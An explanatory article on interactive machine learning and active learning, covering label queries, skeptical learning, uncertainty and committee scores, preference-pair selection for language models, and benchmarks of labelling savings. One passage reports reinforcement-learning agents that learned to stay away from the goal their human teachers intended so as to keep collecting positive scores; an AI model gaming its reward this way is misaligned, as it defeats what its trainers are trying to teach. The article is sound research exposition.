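# Interactive machine learning: how systems ask people for labels, question the answers and learn from the exchange

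## What does an interactive learning system ask of a person?

In interactive machine learning, a person supplies information while a computer model is being trained, sees what the model does with it, and then supplies more. Most of the models are classifiers, programs that sort items into a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or hand or background for a patch of an image. A learning algorithm works out the sorting criteria from training data, a collection of items that already have labels. A label is the class that an annotator has assigned to an item. The annotator may be an expert, a paid worker or the person using the system.

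### The training loop

A hypothetical support desk receives 10,000 customer messages a month and has to sort them into urgent, routine and spam. The conventional way to automate the sorting is to do all the labelling first and train once. Staff label 5,000 old messages, then a developer trains a classifier on them, checks it against messages set aside for testing, and installs it. If the classifier confuses outage reports with ordinary complaints, the staff find out only after they have finished labelling. They will also have spent a fair share of their effort on near-identical adverts that did nothing to improve the classifier after the first few dozen.

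An interactive system starts with much less, say 100 labelled messages and a rough first classifier, and then goes round a loop:

1. The classifier gives every unlabelled message a probability for each class. The three probabilities add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.
2. The system picks a message and asks an annotator for its label.
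3. The annotator answers.
4. The labelled message joins the training data and the algorithm updates the classifier, which changes the predictions for the messages still waiting.

A model might give a password reset request probabilities of 0.05 urgent, 0.93 routine and 0.02 spam, so there is little point in asking a person about it. It might give "Your account is locked, act now" 0.41 urgent, 0.14 routine and 0.45 spam. That message could be a phishing attempt or a customer pasting in a lockout notice, and a person who opens it can tell which.

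The loop ends when the classifier does well enough on a separate set of test messages, or when the money runs out. Margatina and Aletras (2023) describe the same cycle for research on text in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*. They point out that a developer can always retrain a bad model but cannot recover a labelling budget spent on the wrong items.

When the system picks the items, as it does here, the method is called active learning. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a mathematical review, contrasts this with machine teaching, in which the person picks the examples with the learner in mind. Many interactive systems mix the two. If an employee at the desk notices that refund requests keep landing in spam and drags five of them into routine, the employee is teaching the system without being asked.

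### Four kinds of question

People can give a learning system more than labels. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) lists eight kinds of human input to AI systems: example data, labels, ratings of results, behaviour that the system records in passing (clicks, purchases, sensor readings), accepting or rejecting a rule, editing a rule, accepting or rejecting an explanation, and editing an explanation. It adds two rarer exchanges, in which the system criticises the person's input or the person explains a decision. Apart from recorded behaviour, which doesn't answer a question, most of these inputs answer one of four questions.

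*What is this item?* is the plain request for a label. Dix and colleagues mention using it for items on which the algorithm has low confidence, and they count star ratings and thumbs-up buttons as a kind of labelling after the fact. It is the easiest question to answer, and most research has focused on it, but each answer covers only one item.

With *Is this rule right?*, the system shows the person an if-then rule that it has inferred from the data. At the support desk, the rule might be: if the message contains "down" and the sender has a paid account, then urgent. The person can accept the rule, reject it or change part of it, as users could in some versions of Query-by-Browsing, a database tool from the 1990s. One answer can settle the labels of hundreds of messages, so accepting a flawed rule can mislabel hundreds, including messages like "I'd like to pay down my balance". The question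 makes sense only where the model has rules that a person can read.

An interactive learning system can ask "Are you sure of that label?" to challenge an answer the person has already given. Suppose an annotator labels "Site down since 9, please help" as routine, having labelled an almost identical message as urgent on Monday. In skeptical learning, the system asks the question when it is more confident in its own prediction than in the annotator's answer, and it may show Monday's message as a counterexample. The annotator can keep the new label, change it, or correct Monday's, so the exchange may repair the training data without adding to it. Dix and colleagues describe this exchange, in which the expert offers labelled examples and the system replies with conflicting ones, as "a form of 'conversation' where each utterance is a labeled data item".

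A system that asks *Why?* is asking a person for the reason behind a judgement. In an example from Dix and colleagues, an expert rates a candidate's CV as a good fit for an academic job because the candidate has a PhD and many publications. For the next candidate, the same expert might cite industrial experience and grant income. Both reasons can be sincere, but they are awkward for a learning algorithm to use because neither is a rule for all candidates. *Why?* is the least developed of the four questions. *Talking Back* proposes interfaces and algorithms for it but tests none of them.

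### Where the idea came from

Dix and colleagues credit the term "interactive machine learning" to Malcolm Ware and four co-authors, who published *Interactive machine learning* (2001), but the system in that paper asked the user almost nothing. It was a tool for building a decision tree, which sorts items into classes through a series of branching tests. Ware describes the procedure in *userClassifier*, the notes to a version for the Weka machine-learning software. The user picks two attributes of the data, sees every item plotted against them, and draws a polygon around a group of points. The polygon becomes a branch of the tree. At any branch, the user can also hand over to an automatic algorithm.

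Users who knew nothing of the subject matter could often build good classifiers this way without an algorithm's help. They did well when a few attributes were enough for good predictions, but the standard algorithms had the advantage when many attributes interacted. At the support desk, a plot of message length against number of links might let an employee draw a boundary around most of the spam. The plot would be little help in finding urgent messages, which differ from routine ones in wording and context.

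The loop is much easier to recognise in the second early paper, by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, also called *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). Its tool, Crayons, let people with no background in the field train a classifier for images by painting. A user brushed over some pixels as foreground and others as background, the system returned the whole image divided up accordingly, and the user painted again wherever the division was wrong. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, report that most of the users in the trials said they were looking for the parts that the classifier had got wrong. The choice of training data depended on the classifier's output, in other words, although the system never posed a question. (Amershi and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen with introducing the term to human-computer interaction. Ware's paper had come out two years earlier in the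 *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, so the credit to Ware looks safer.)

*Power to the People* builds an argument from examples like these, one of which is a project to sort protein structures into families. Machine-learning specialists would compute a grouping and meet with the biochemists, who would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists would then adjust the parameters and recompute everything for the next meeting. Interactive learning replaces this cycle with rapid updates, each focused on one aspect of the model and small enough for the person to see what their input did. Because the person and the model then keep changing in response to each other, Amershi and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot evaluate the algorithm by itself and must also study the people who answer.

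The people who teach an interactive learning system are not oracles, the field's word for sources of labels that are always available and always right. In experiments by Maya Cakmak, people taught a robot that kept asking about examples of its own choosing. The robot learned faster, but its teachers found the stream of questions annoying, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching. When the robot could ask only at the teacher's invitation, it learned just as fast and people liked it better.

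In teaching by reward, a person scores what a simulated agent does, and people give more positive scores than negative ones. This causes a problem when the agent adds up reward over the long run and the task ends at the goal. Reaching the goal stops the positive scores, so the agent gets more reward by staying away. Many agents did learn to avoid the goal that their users were trying to teach them, and it took studies with real users to find out why.

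Amershi and colleagues chose their cases to show how much the user matters, but interaction does not always help. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, by Wu, Weld and Heer, combined computer simulations with experiments in which people adjusted which features a classifier used to tell positive from negative opinions. On average the adjustments did not improve the classifier, and they could cause overfitting, where a model picks up quirks of its training data that do not hold for new items.

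### Why so many experiments leave the person out

Many experiments on active learning nevertheless involve no human annotator. *ATGen* (2025), a benchmark for systems that generate text, uses a set-up it calls "widely used". The experimenter hides the correct answers in a dataset that already has them. Each time the system selects an item, a program called a simulated annotator supplies the stored answer.

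Researchers simulate people with stored answers because a fair comparison of selection methods with real people would mean repeating the whole loop, with fresh labels, for every method. Margatina and Aletras calculate that a modest study with five methods, ten rounds, five datasets and five random starting points would require training 1,250 models. With stored answers, nobody has to provide new labels, and anyone can repeat the experiment exactly. They regard simulation as indispensable for developing new methods, and it is hard to see how the field could do without it.

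Simulations assume that every item takes equally long to label. Items that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too, so a method that seeks them out can save less time with real annotators than a simulation suggests. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of researchers and practitioners who work with language, found that uncertain savings were still one of the three main obstacles to using active learning, as a similar survey had found more than 15 years earlier. The differences in labelling time may be part of the reason.

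The data are also cleaner than real-world data, because people who publish datasets often collect several labels per item and discard the items on which annotators disagreed. The message about the locked account might therefore have been left out. Storing one answer per item also assumes that there is one right answer. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) examines tasks for which that assumption fails.

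Margatina and Aletras give reasons why simulations could overestimate or underestimate how well active learning works. Simulations overestimate it when the experimenter starts from a balanced sample, which requires knowing the labels in advance, or when the data come from a single period and so never drift. They can underestimate it in a tidy, uniform dataset, where a random sample is already about as informative as a chosen one, and in a messy dataset, where the system may waste questions on garbled items that a real team would have thrown out. They lean towards underestimation but call this a conjecture.

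Few studies make direct comparisons with people. *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning* (Tegen, Davidsson and Persson, 2023) compared 18 volunteers with a program that always answered correctly. Both had to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with one, three, six or nine photographs on the screen and four seconds per screen. Once the classifier could make predictions, the system preselected its guesses and took them as the volunteer's labels unless the volunteer changed them. With one or three photographs, the volunteers and the program trained about equally good classifiers. With six, the volunteers' classifiers started out worse but caught up, and with nine they stayed worse.

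The workload also affected which method worked better. When there were few photographs, showing all of them worked as well as showing only those with uncertain predictions, or slightly better. As the number rose, showing only the uncertain ones worked better. Testing with an always-correct program could not have shown how much of this was due to people being tired or hurried, because such a program is as accurate with nine photographs as with one. This was one easy task with one simple algorithm, so the size of the gap may not be the same in other settings.

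Some experimenters replace the person with a stand-in that makes mistakes, usually another classifier. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked this approach against freelance workers in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*. Nine or ten workers labelled each of three sets of 3,000 texts. They averaged 74 per cent accuracy on news items, 79 per cent on consumer complaints and 57 per cent on film plots, and declined to label between 3 and 8 per cent of the texts. On 89 of the news items, every worker disagreed with the stored answer. One of these items reported that currency traders were gloomy about the dollar. Its stored label was "world", but nine of the ten workers chose "business", as many readers would.

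Totakura and colleagues then replaced the workers who had labelled the news items with ten classifiers, whose accuracies ranged from 56 to 83 per cent. The model trained on the classifiers' labels mostly failed to improve or got worse. One of the better methods peaked at 88.3 per cent accuracy, compared with over 89 per cent with human labels. The difference is small and comes from one dataset, but in this case the simulation made active learning look worse than it was. A likely reason is that the classifiers had learned from the same 500 items as the model they were training, so their labels added little information.

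All this concerns the first of the four questions, and the others are harder to simulate. If the stored label is correct by definition, every challenge to it is a mistake. An experimenter who wants to test challenges therefore has to plant errors and decide how often the program will correct them when challenged, which is most of what the experiment was meant to find out. Labelled datasets also rarely include reasons for the labels.

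Language models can produce replies to all four questions, and researchers already use them as simulated customers to test customer-service agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 such tasks. On an index of resemblance to human behaviour and feedback, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and tended to change course quietly where people would have complained about an error. More capable models did not reliably behave more like people. The conversations were about flights and orders and involved no labelling, but a simulated annotator that gave way as easily would make almost any challenge to its labels look successful. *On Evaluating User Simulators for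 Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes judging a simulator partly by whether tests run with it support reliable comparisons between agents.

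## Which items should the system ask a person to label?

Ideally, an active learning system would ask for the label that would improve the classifier most, but it can't tell which one that is without already knowing the labels. Systems instead rank the unlabelled items by an estimate of how useful their labels would be, most often the classifier's uncertainty about each item. Lewis and Gale used this method, called uncertainty sampling, to train text classifiers in 1994. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) notes that it is still among the most popular methods because it is easy to apply. Any classifier that outputs probabilities already provides the numbers needed for the ranking.

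### Three uncertainty scores

Let p₁ be the probability of an item's most likely class, p₂ that of the second most likely, and so on. The standard scores are:

- Least confidence: 1 − p₁. The system asks about the item with the highest value.
- Margin: p₁ − p₂. The system asks about the item with the lowest value.
- Entropy: −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), with a term for every class. The system asks about the item with the highest value.

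Suppose the support desk's classifier gives "The invoices page has been slow since this morning" probabilities of 0.50 urgent, 0.49 routine and 0.01 spam. A second message reads "See below" and contains a long forwarded thread. It gets 0.40 urgent, 0.30 routine and 0.30 spam.

| Score | Slow invoices page | "See below" | Message chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | "See below" |
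| Margin | 0.01 | 0.10 | Slow invoices page |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 1.09 | "See below" |

The classifier gives the first message almost no chance of being spam and nearly equal probabilities of being in the other two classes, so the margin is tiny. For the second message, all three classes remain plausible, and the entropy of 1.09 is close to the three-class maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Least confidence uses only the top probability in a prediction, margin uses the top two, and entropy uses them all. *Active Learning with Point Supervision for Cost-Effective Panicle Detection in Cereal Crops* (2019) cites this limitation of least confidence as a reason to prefer the other two. With a fourth class, say sales, one message might get (0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0) and another (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.15). Least confidence and margin give both messages the same score, so the choice between them is left to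 chance, while entropy ranks the second higher (1.30 against 1.09).

A score that uses more of the prediction isn't always better. If the desk mainly cares about sending each message to the right queue, margin is a good fit because it selects the messages whose predicted queue could change with a little more evidence. Entropy suits a developer who wants all the probabilities to be good, but with dozens of classes, many small probabilities for implausible classes can inflate it. With only two classes, the choice of score doesn't matter, because p₂ is always 1 − p₁ and the three scores produce the same ranking, as *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) points out.

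### Pools, streams and batches

So far the system has had a fixed pool of messages, which it can compare again after every label. A desk that has to route each message as it arrives has a stream instead, so the system must decide immediately whether to ask for a label. It needs a threshold, such as "ask if the margin is below 0.1". The system will hardly ever ask if the threshold is too strict, and will use up the labelling budget too early if it is too loose. The threshold may also need to change as the classifier is retrained, since confidence tends to rise with training.

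One compromise is to collect a small batch and set the threshold from its scores. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, do this with prompts for training a language model. They use Otsu's method from image processing, which tests every way of splitting the sorted scores into a low group and a high group. It keeps the split that maximises w₀w₁(u₀ − u₁)², where w₀ and w₁ are the two groups' shares of the items and u₀ and u₁ are their average scores. The high group goes to the annotator. The number of questions varies from batch to batch, and nobody has to tune a threshold by hand.

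Batches also suit the people labelling, who would rather label 50 messages in one sitting than wait for the classifier to retrain after each one. But the 50 messages the classifier is most uncertain about may be very similar. During an outage affecting a new product, they could all be rewordings of the same complaint. One label would have been enough for the classifier to handle most of the others, but the system chose all 50 before it had any of their labels.

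Most remedies trade some uncertainty for diversity. The simplest is to take the 500 most uncertain messages, group them by wording into 50 clusters and ask about one from each. The core-set approach ignores uncertainty and picks messages so that every unlabelled message is close to a chosen one. BADGE considers both uncertainty and diversity. For each message, it calculates how the classifier's parameters would shift if the predicted label were correct. Uncertain messages produce large shifts, and different kinds of message produce shifts in different directions, so BADGE picks messages whose shifts are far apart, which tend to be both uncertain and varied.

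### Committees and the two kinds of uncertainty

A single classifier's probabilities don't show how much they depend on chance details of its training. Query by committee, a method from 1992, trains several models on the same set of labels and asks a person to label the items on which the models disagree. The models have to differ somehow, for instance in their random starting values or in the part of the labelled data each is trained on.

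Vote entropy is a common measure of the disagreement. It is the sum over all classes of −(V(c)/K) ln(V(c)/K), where K is the number of committee members and V(c) is the number who vote for class c. A unanimous committee of five scores 0, a 3–2 split scores 0.67, and a 2–2–1 split scores 1.05. In AERO, the committee members are reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. Each votes for its favourite among 20 answers to the same prompt.

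Counting votes ignores how sure each member is. Suppose four models put the probability of "urgent" at 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, with the rest on "routine". The vote is tied, but the models nearly agree that the message is a toss-up. The vote would also be tied if two models were nearly certain of "urgent" and two of "routine", but then the models would strongly disagree. *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (2023) uses the usual terms for this distinction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has yet to learn, and more data would reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the item.

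The committee's probabilities can separate the two. Suppose all four models give the message "Any news on this?" a 0.5 probability of being urgent rather than routine. For a fault report about a product launched last week, two models give 0.95 and two give 0.05. The average prediction is 0.5 for both messages, so every score in the table above would rate them equally uncertain. The entropy of that average is 0.69. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models' predictions gives a measure of how much the models disagree. That average is 0.69 for "Any news on this?", which leaves 0, and 0.20 for the fault report, which leaves 0.49. A selection method called BALD is based on this measure. *Bridging Diversity and Uncertainty in Active learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training* (2024) describes BALD as picking the items that yield the most information about the model's parameters.

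A label for the fault report shows which pair of models was right, and the answer applies to every later message about the new product. Labelling "Any news on this?" teaches the classifier very little, because ten employees would perhaps split evenly between urgent and routine, as the classifier already predicted. If only one employee labels it, the training data treat that person's choice as the correct answer, even though the other choice was equally likely. A system that ranks messages by plain entropy may keep returning to ones like this, because their entropy never falls.

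Whether a message is ambiguous depends on the classifier's inputs. "Any news on this?" might be easy to classify if the inputs included earlier messages in the thread, but collecting more labels won't add those messages. A manager may also want to see ambiguous messages, for example because they can reveal that nobody has properly defined "urgent".

Singhal and colleagues built the distinction into AERO by discarding any pair of answers for which the members' average entropy is above 0.6. For a single model, that corresponds to a preference probability between 0.29 and 0.71. Switching the filter off barely changed the results for most of training and made them slightly worse later on. But in this experiment a reward model supplied the labels and always gave the same answer to the same question, so ambiguous pairs did not produce the inconsistent labels that the filter is meant to keep out.

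### Where selection goes wrong

All of these methods rely on the model's estimates of its own uncertainty, which are useful only if the model is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right about nine in ten of the messages it classifies with a confidence of 0.9.

With two classes, uniform overconfidence lowers every uncertainty score but doesn't change their order, so a system that chooses items from a pool asks the same questions as before. A system that asks only when uncertainty passes a fixed threshold asks too few. Uneven overconfidence does more harm because it can hide errors in a whole group of items. If a classifier has a confidence of 0.97 on billing messages and 0.75 on outage reports, but is right about 80 per cent of the time on each, the system asks only about outage reports, although the classifier is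 wrong just as often on billing messages.

Outliers cause a different kind of waste. If a customer pastes in 300 lines of server log, the message goes to the top of the ranking because no class fits it. But nothing else in the pool resembles it, so its label won't help with other messages. A common fix is to multiply an item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from scores for its actions. In this case, only some of the actions in a fixed dataset will get a score. In the paper's example, the agent is taking a long detour, and selecting by uncertainty alone can pick a spot far from any good route, where a score may not help shorten the path. The paper's method, SURE, picks uncertain spots that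 also lie on a reachable path towards places the current model rates highly. This makes better use of each score but relies even more on the current model.

Early on, the current model may be a poor guide to which items need labels. If only four of the desk's first 100 labelled messages are urgent, the classifier's boundary around "urgent" is mostly guesswork, and so is its list of messages near that boundary. Zhao and Jun (2026) saw this effect in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, where they trained a model to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, adding 50 labelled pairs at a time. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first and caught up later. A method that ignored the labels and spread its choices over the data did well early and then stopped improving. A system can instead choose its first batch at random, as *Active Learning for Argument Mining* (2021)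 does, or begin with a diverse set and bring in uncertainty once the classifier has learned from some labels.

Confident mistakes are the hardest failures to notice. Suppose the classifier has learned from early adverts that "free" means spam. It then gives "Our free trial ended early and nobody can log in" a spam probability of 0.98. The message is at the bottom of every ranking, so the system never asks anyone about it, and the classifier keeps the rule. A committee doesn't help if all its members learned the same rule from the same adverts. A Gaussian process, a type of model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the labelled data, can help with mistakes about unfamiliar kinds of message, but this message resembles ones already labelled.

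The desk can find confident mistakes by checking messages at random. If 2 per cent of the messages are confident mistakes, a random sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. The desk needs a random sample anyway to measure accuracy, because the messages the system selects are harder than average and would make the classifier look worse than it is.

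### Choosing which answers people compare

Developers of language models also have to decide what to ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, each item is a pair of answers to a prompt, and the label is a person's choice of the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for A gives 0.88.

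A system can generate answers more easily than people can judge them, so it can generate many and ask about only a few pairs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) generate 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. A committee of 100 small networks, attached to a shared reward model, predicts a person's choice for every pair, and the system asks about the pair on which the predictions vary most.

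In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The networks' predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." The first pair shows the reason for measuring disagreement. Its two answers mean the same thing, so the predicted preference should be near 0.5, and uncertainty sampling would rank the pair near the top. But all 100 networks make nearly the same prediction, so ranking by variance puts the pair last.

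With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched conventional training on 200,000, but that gain comes from the whole algorithm, which also updates the language model continuously. The choices came from a simulator built on a larger language model.

Zhao and Jun argue against choosing pairs by the size of the uncertainty alone. Suppose the reward model estimates that answer A leads answer B by 1.5, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.5, and that C leads D by 0.05, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.3. The first interval is much wider, but all of it is above zero, so the preference for A is already clear. The second includes zero, so the order of C and D is still uncertain. Zhao and Jun therefore rank pairs by the half-width of the interval minus the absolute value of the estimated lead. That gives 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 for the first pair and 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2 for the second, so the system selects C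 and D for a person to label.

They prove that the difference can be large. When there are d unrelated comparisons, one with a small true lead of ε and the rest with a lead of 1, a method that uses only the width of the intervals spreads its questions almost evenly. It needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every comparison right, while their method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a smallest lead of 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

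About half of those 200 labels go to a single pair for which people have almost no preference. This makes sense for Zhao and Jun's aim, which is to get every comparison right. A developer who wants a better chatbot may not care which of two nearly equal answers ranks higher, and AERO's filter would discard such pairs.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested how much the purpose of the labels matters. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and compared different rules for picking the pair that a language model would judge. They used the resulting data both to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model directly on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The figures are gains over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

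| How the system picks the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest predicted gap in quality, by random draws from the estimates (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap on an optimistic estimate (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The most uncertain pairs were worse than random ones for fine-tuning and about as good for the reward model, where the difference was below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise on that test. They explain that large gaps worked well because a good answer next to a clearly worse one gives a cleaner training signal than two answers of similar quality.

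But if the system can already predict a large gap, it can often guess the label too, which makes the pair a poor question by the usual standards of active learning. One of the comparison methods asked for no labels. It paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's was better. This method had the highest fine-tuning score, +0.137, but it scored only +0.100 for the reward model and did much worse with two other fine-tuning algorithms. At least for DPO, then, much of the benefit seems to come from which answers are in the training data, and rather little from the judge's labels.

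In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose pairs based on how they affect the final language model. They choose all the pairs before collecting any labels, which suits developers who send annotators one large batch. They prove that with n labelled pairs, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount proportional to tr(IΣ⁺)/n. The matrix Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction in which the model's parameters could move, Σ⁺ is its (pseudo)inverse, and I measures how much each direction affects the model's behaviour.

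In the simplest case the trace, tr, is a sum of ratios, importance divided by coverage. With two directions of importance 9 and 1, splitting the comparisons equally gives 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. Splitting them 90 to 10, in proportion to importance, also gives 20. The best split, 75 to 25, gives 16. The formula therefore assigns more of the budget to the more important direction, but far from all of it, and it discourages redundant pairs without a separate rule for diversity.

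The matrices depend on the parameters of the ideal model, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues substitute those of the starting model. In simulations, this substitution came close to the ideal choice, while comparing the answers that the starting model was most likely to give worked poorly. They also trained a model on half of a set of 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers, selecting the half either with the formula or arbitrarily. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's answers more often when the formula had selected the pairs. They did not test the formula against a committee or any other active method on those data.

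Choosing items at random can work about as well as choosing them more selectively. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts with the most uncertain answers and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The method had little or no advantage over random pairs on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The exception was a small model, Gemma-2B, trained to give harmless answers. With random pairs, some runs badly damaged its general abilities, and the method largely prevented this.

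In AERO, by contrast, choosing prompts for labelling by disagreement did better than choosing the same share at random, at every budget Singhal and colleagues compared. They also used small models, so model size doesn't explain the conflict. Where the answers came from may explain part of it. Oh and colleagues drew all their answers from the model in training, and suggest that such a pool is already so informative that the model learns nearly as much from a random pair as from a chosen one. Melikidze and colleagues, who found large differences between selection rules, had answers from 30 models of very uneven quality. But AERO also drew its answers from the model in training, so the selection rule must matter too, and Oh and colleagues tried only one.

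## How much time and labelling does this selection save?

Researchers usually measure the saving from active learning in labels. They compare how many a model needs to reach a given accuracy when the system picks the items and when the items are chosen at random. An early paper, *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994), reported that uncertainty sampling cut the labels needed to categorise newswire stories by as much as 500-fold.

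Savings on that scale are plausible when a class is very rare. If one story in 1,000 is about a topic, an editor who labels random stories reads about 1,000 to find each one on that topic. A classifier trained on a few examples can score the whole pool and select borderline stories for the editor to label, and far more of these are on topic. The support desk, with three classes of reasonable size, has much less to gain. Later studies on more ordinary data mostly report small gains, along with some losses.

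### Small gains, and data that suit one model

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, compared uncertainty sampling with random choice on four text datasets. They trained a support vector machine, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a neural network that reads a text word by word) on each dataset, with a simulated annotator labelling 10 or 20 per cent of the pool. Averaged over ten runs, uncertainty sampling gave higher accuracy in 17 of the 24 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. The differences ranged from −1.9 to +1.8 percentage points. On a dataset of questions classified by subject, all three classifiers were less accurate with uncertainty sampling than with random choice at 10 per cent of the pool, but more accurate at 20 per cent.

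Lowell and colleagues also tried two committee-based methods. At least one method usually beat random choice on a given dataset, but the method that did so varied between datasets. To find out in advance which one suits its data, a team has to label a random sample for comparison, which uses up the labels it hoped to save.

They also tested the effect of changing models. Labelled data are expensive and tend to outlast the classifier that selected them, so a new classifier will probably be trained on items that were difficult for the old one. When the LSTM was trained on items selected by one of the other two classifiers, it did worse than with random items in 14 of 16 comparisons. The other two classifiers did better with items selected by another classifier, beating random items in 18 of 32 comparisons and doing worse in 13. When the task was to find names of people, places and organisations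 in text, items selected by another model matched or beat random items in all eight comparisons.

So the harm depends on the task and on the pair of models. A random sample avoids this risk because it isn't chosen around one model's weaknesses. A team that expects to replace its classifier soon has a reason to choose at least some items at random.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Those classifiers predate today's language models, but the gains are not much more dependable with newer classifiers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They tested four selection methods (entropy, BALD, core-set and BADGE), each starting from 30 labelled comments and adding 50 at a time until it had 530. They ran the tests with four pretrained language encoders and ten random starting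 points, using labels from people and from language models. None of the methods reliably beat random choice.

Entropy came closest. Hakimi and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged comments that deserve a flag) with recall (the share of comments deserving a flag that get one). With 530 human labels, entropy scored 0.002 to 0.026 higher than random choice, depending on the encoder. With labels from GPT-5.2, its score ranged from 0.019 above random choice to 0.026 below. At the study's rate of about 8 US cents per human label, 530 labels cost $44, so halving the number needed would have saved only about $22.

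The pool may have limited how much selection could help. A language model had already reduced it from 277,902 comments to 25,974 by discarding those that were not about immigration, so much of the search for useful items was done before active learning began. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to an unfiltered pool.

Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, used language models only to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on top. Across ten tasks, margin was the best method more often than any other, but mostly on easy tasks such as sorting news by topic. Entropy and BADGE did better on harder ones, such as telling apart 77 kinds of banking query. Starting from a varied set of items gave an early lead over a random start, but the lead mostly disappeared within five to ten rounds.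 Margin did worse in a comparison of seven methods for labelling long environmental recordings, cited in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), where it was the only method that never beat random choice.

How much selection helps also depends on the labelling budget. In *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026), where the labels are written summaries, selection helped most with a budget of 150 summaries. With budgets of up to 2,000, random choice often caught up. In one set-up, random choice was the first method to reach 90 per cent of the performance of a model trained on the full dataset, after 1,600 summaries. The documents in such datasets are much alike, so selection has little advantage over random choice when the sample is large.

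Some recent methods do better. *REALITrees* (2026) uses a committee of decision trees that fit the data almost equally well. On many datasets it needed less than half as many labels as random choice, while other methods in the comparison often needed twice as many. For three-dimensional medical scans, the method in *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) beat random choice on average over 24 settings, but a version of random choice that favours regions containing the structures of interest still won about a fifth of the comparisons. Each paper introduced the method that won, so I expect smaller savings elsewhere.

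Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers run the experiments. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran about 4.6 million combinations of dataset, starting set, batch size, classifier and selection method, which took 3.6 million processor hours. They then checked whether small random subsets of these combinations ranked the methods in the same order as the full experiment. With fewer than about 2,000 combinations, the rankings varied so much that two studies could easily contradict each other. With about 4,000 or more, the rankings agreed closely. By Gonsior and colleagues' estimates, seven of the 17 earlier studies they list covered fewer than 4,000 combinations. The choice of software also affects the results, as two implementations of one method, QUIRE, produced results with a correlation of only 0.45.

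Most papers also don't report how many labels a method saves, which is the number a team would want. *The Speed-up Factor* (2026) reviews 306 papers that test selection methods. Of these, 169 fix the number of labels and compare the final performance, while only 26 fix the performance and compare the number of labels. A one-point gain in accuracy may be equivalent to adding 50 labels or 5,000, depending on how fast the model is still improving.

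### When fewer labels take just as long

Collecting fewer labels saves time only if the selected items take about as long to label as random ones. Suppose the support desk could reach its target with either 1,000 random messages or 600 selected ones. Staff need 12 seconds to label each random message, but 20 seconds for each selected one because the selected messages are the ambiguous ones. The desk would need 40 per cent fewer labels, but each would take two thirds longer, so both jobs would take 200 minutes.

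If selection reduces the number of labels to a fraction f, it stops saving time once each label takes 1/f times as long. A method that halves the number of labels therefore saves time only if each one takes less than twice as long. If a method needs 10 per cent fewer labels, an increase of about 11 per cent in the time per label cancels the saving, so the small gains in many benchmarks could easily disappear.

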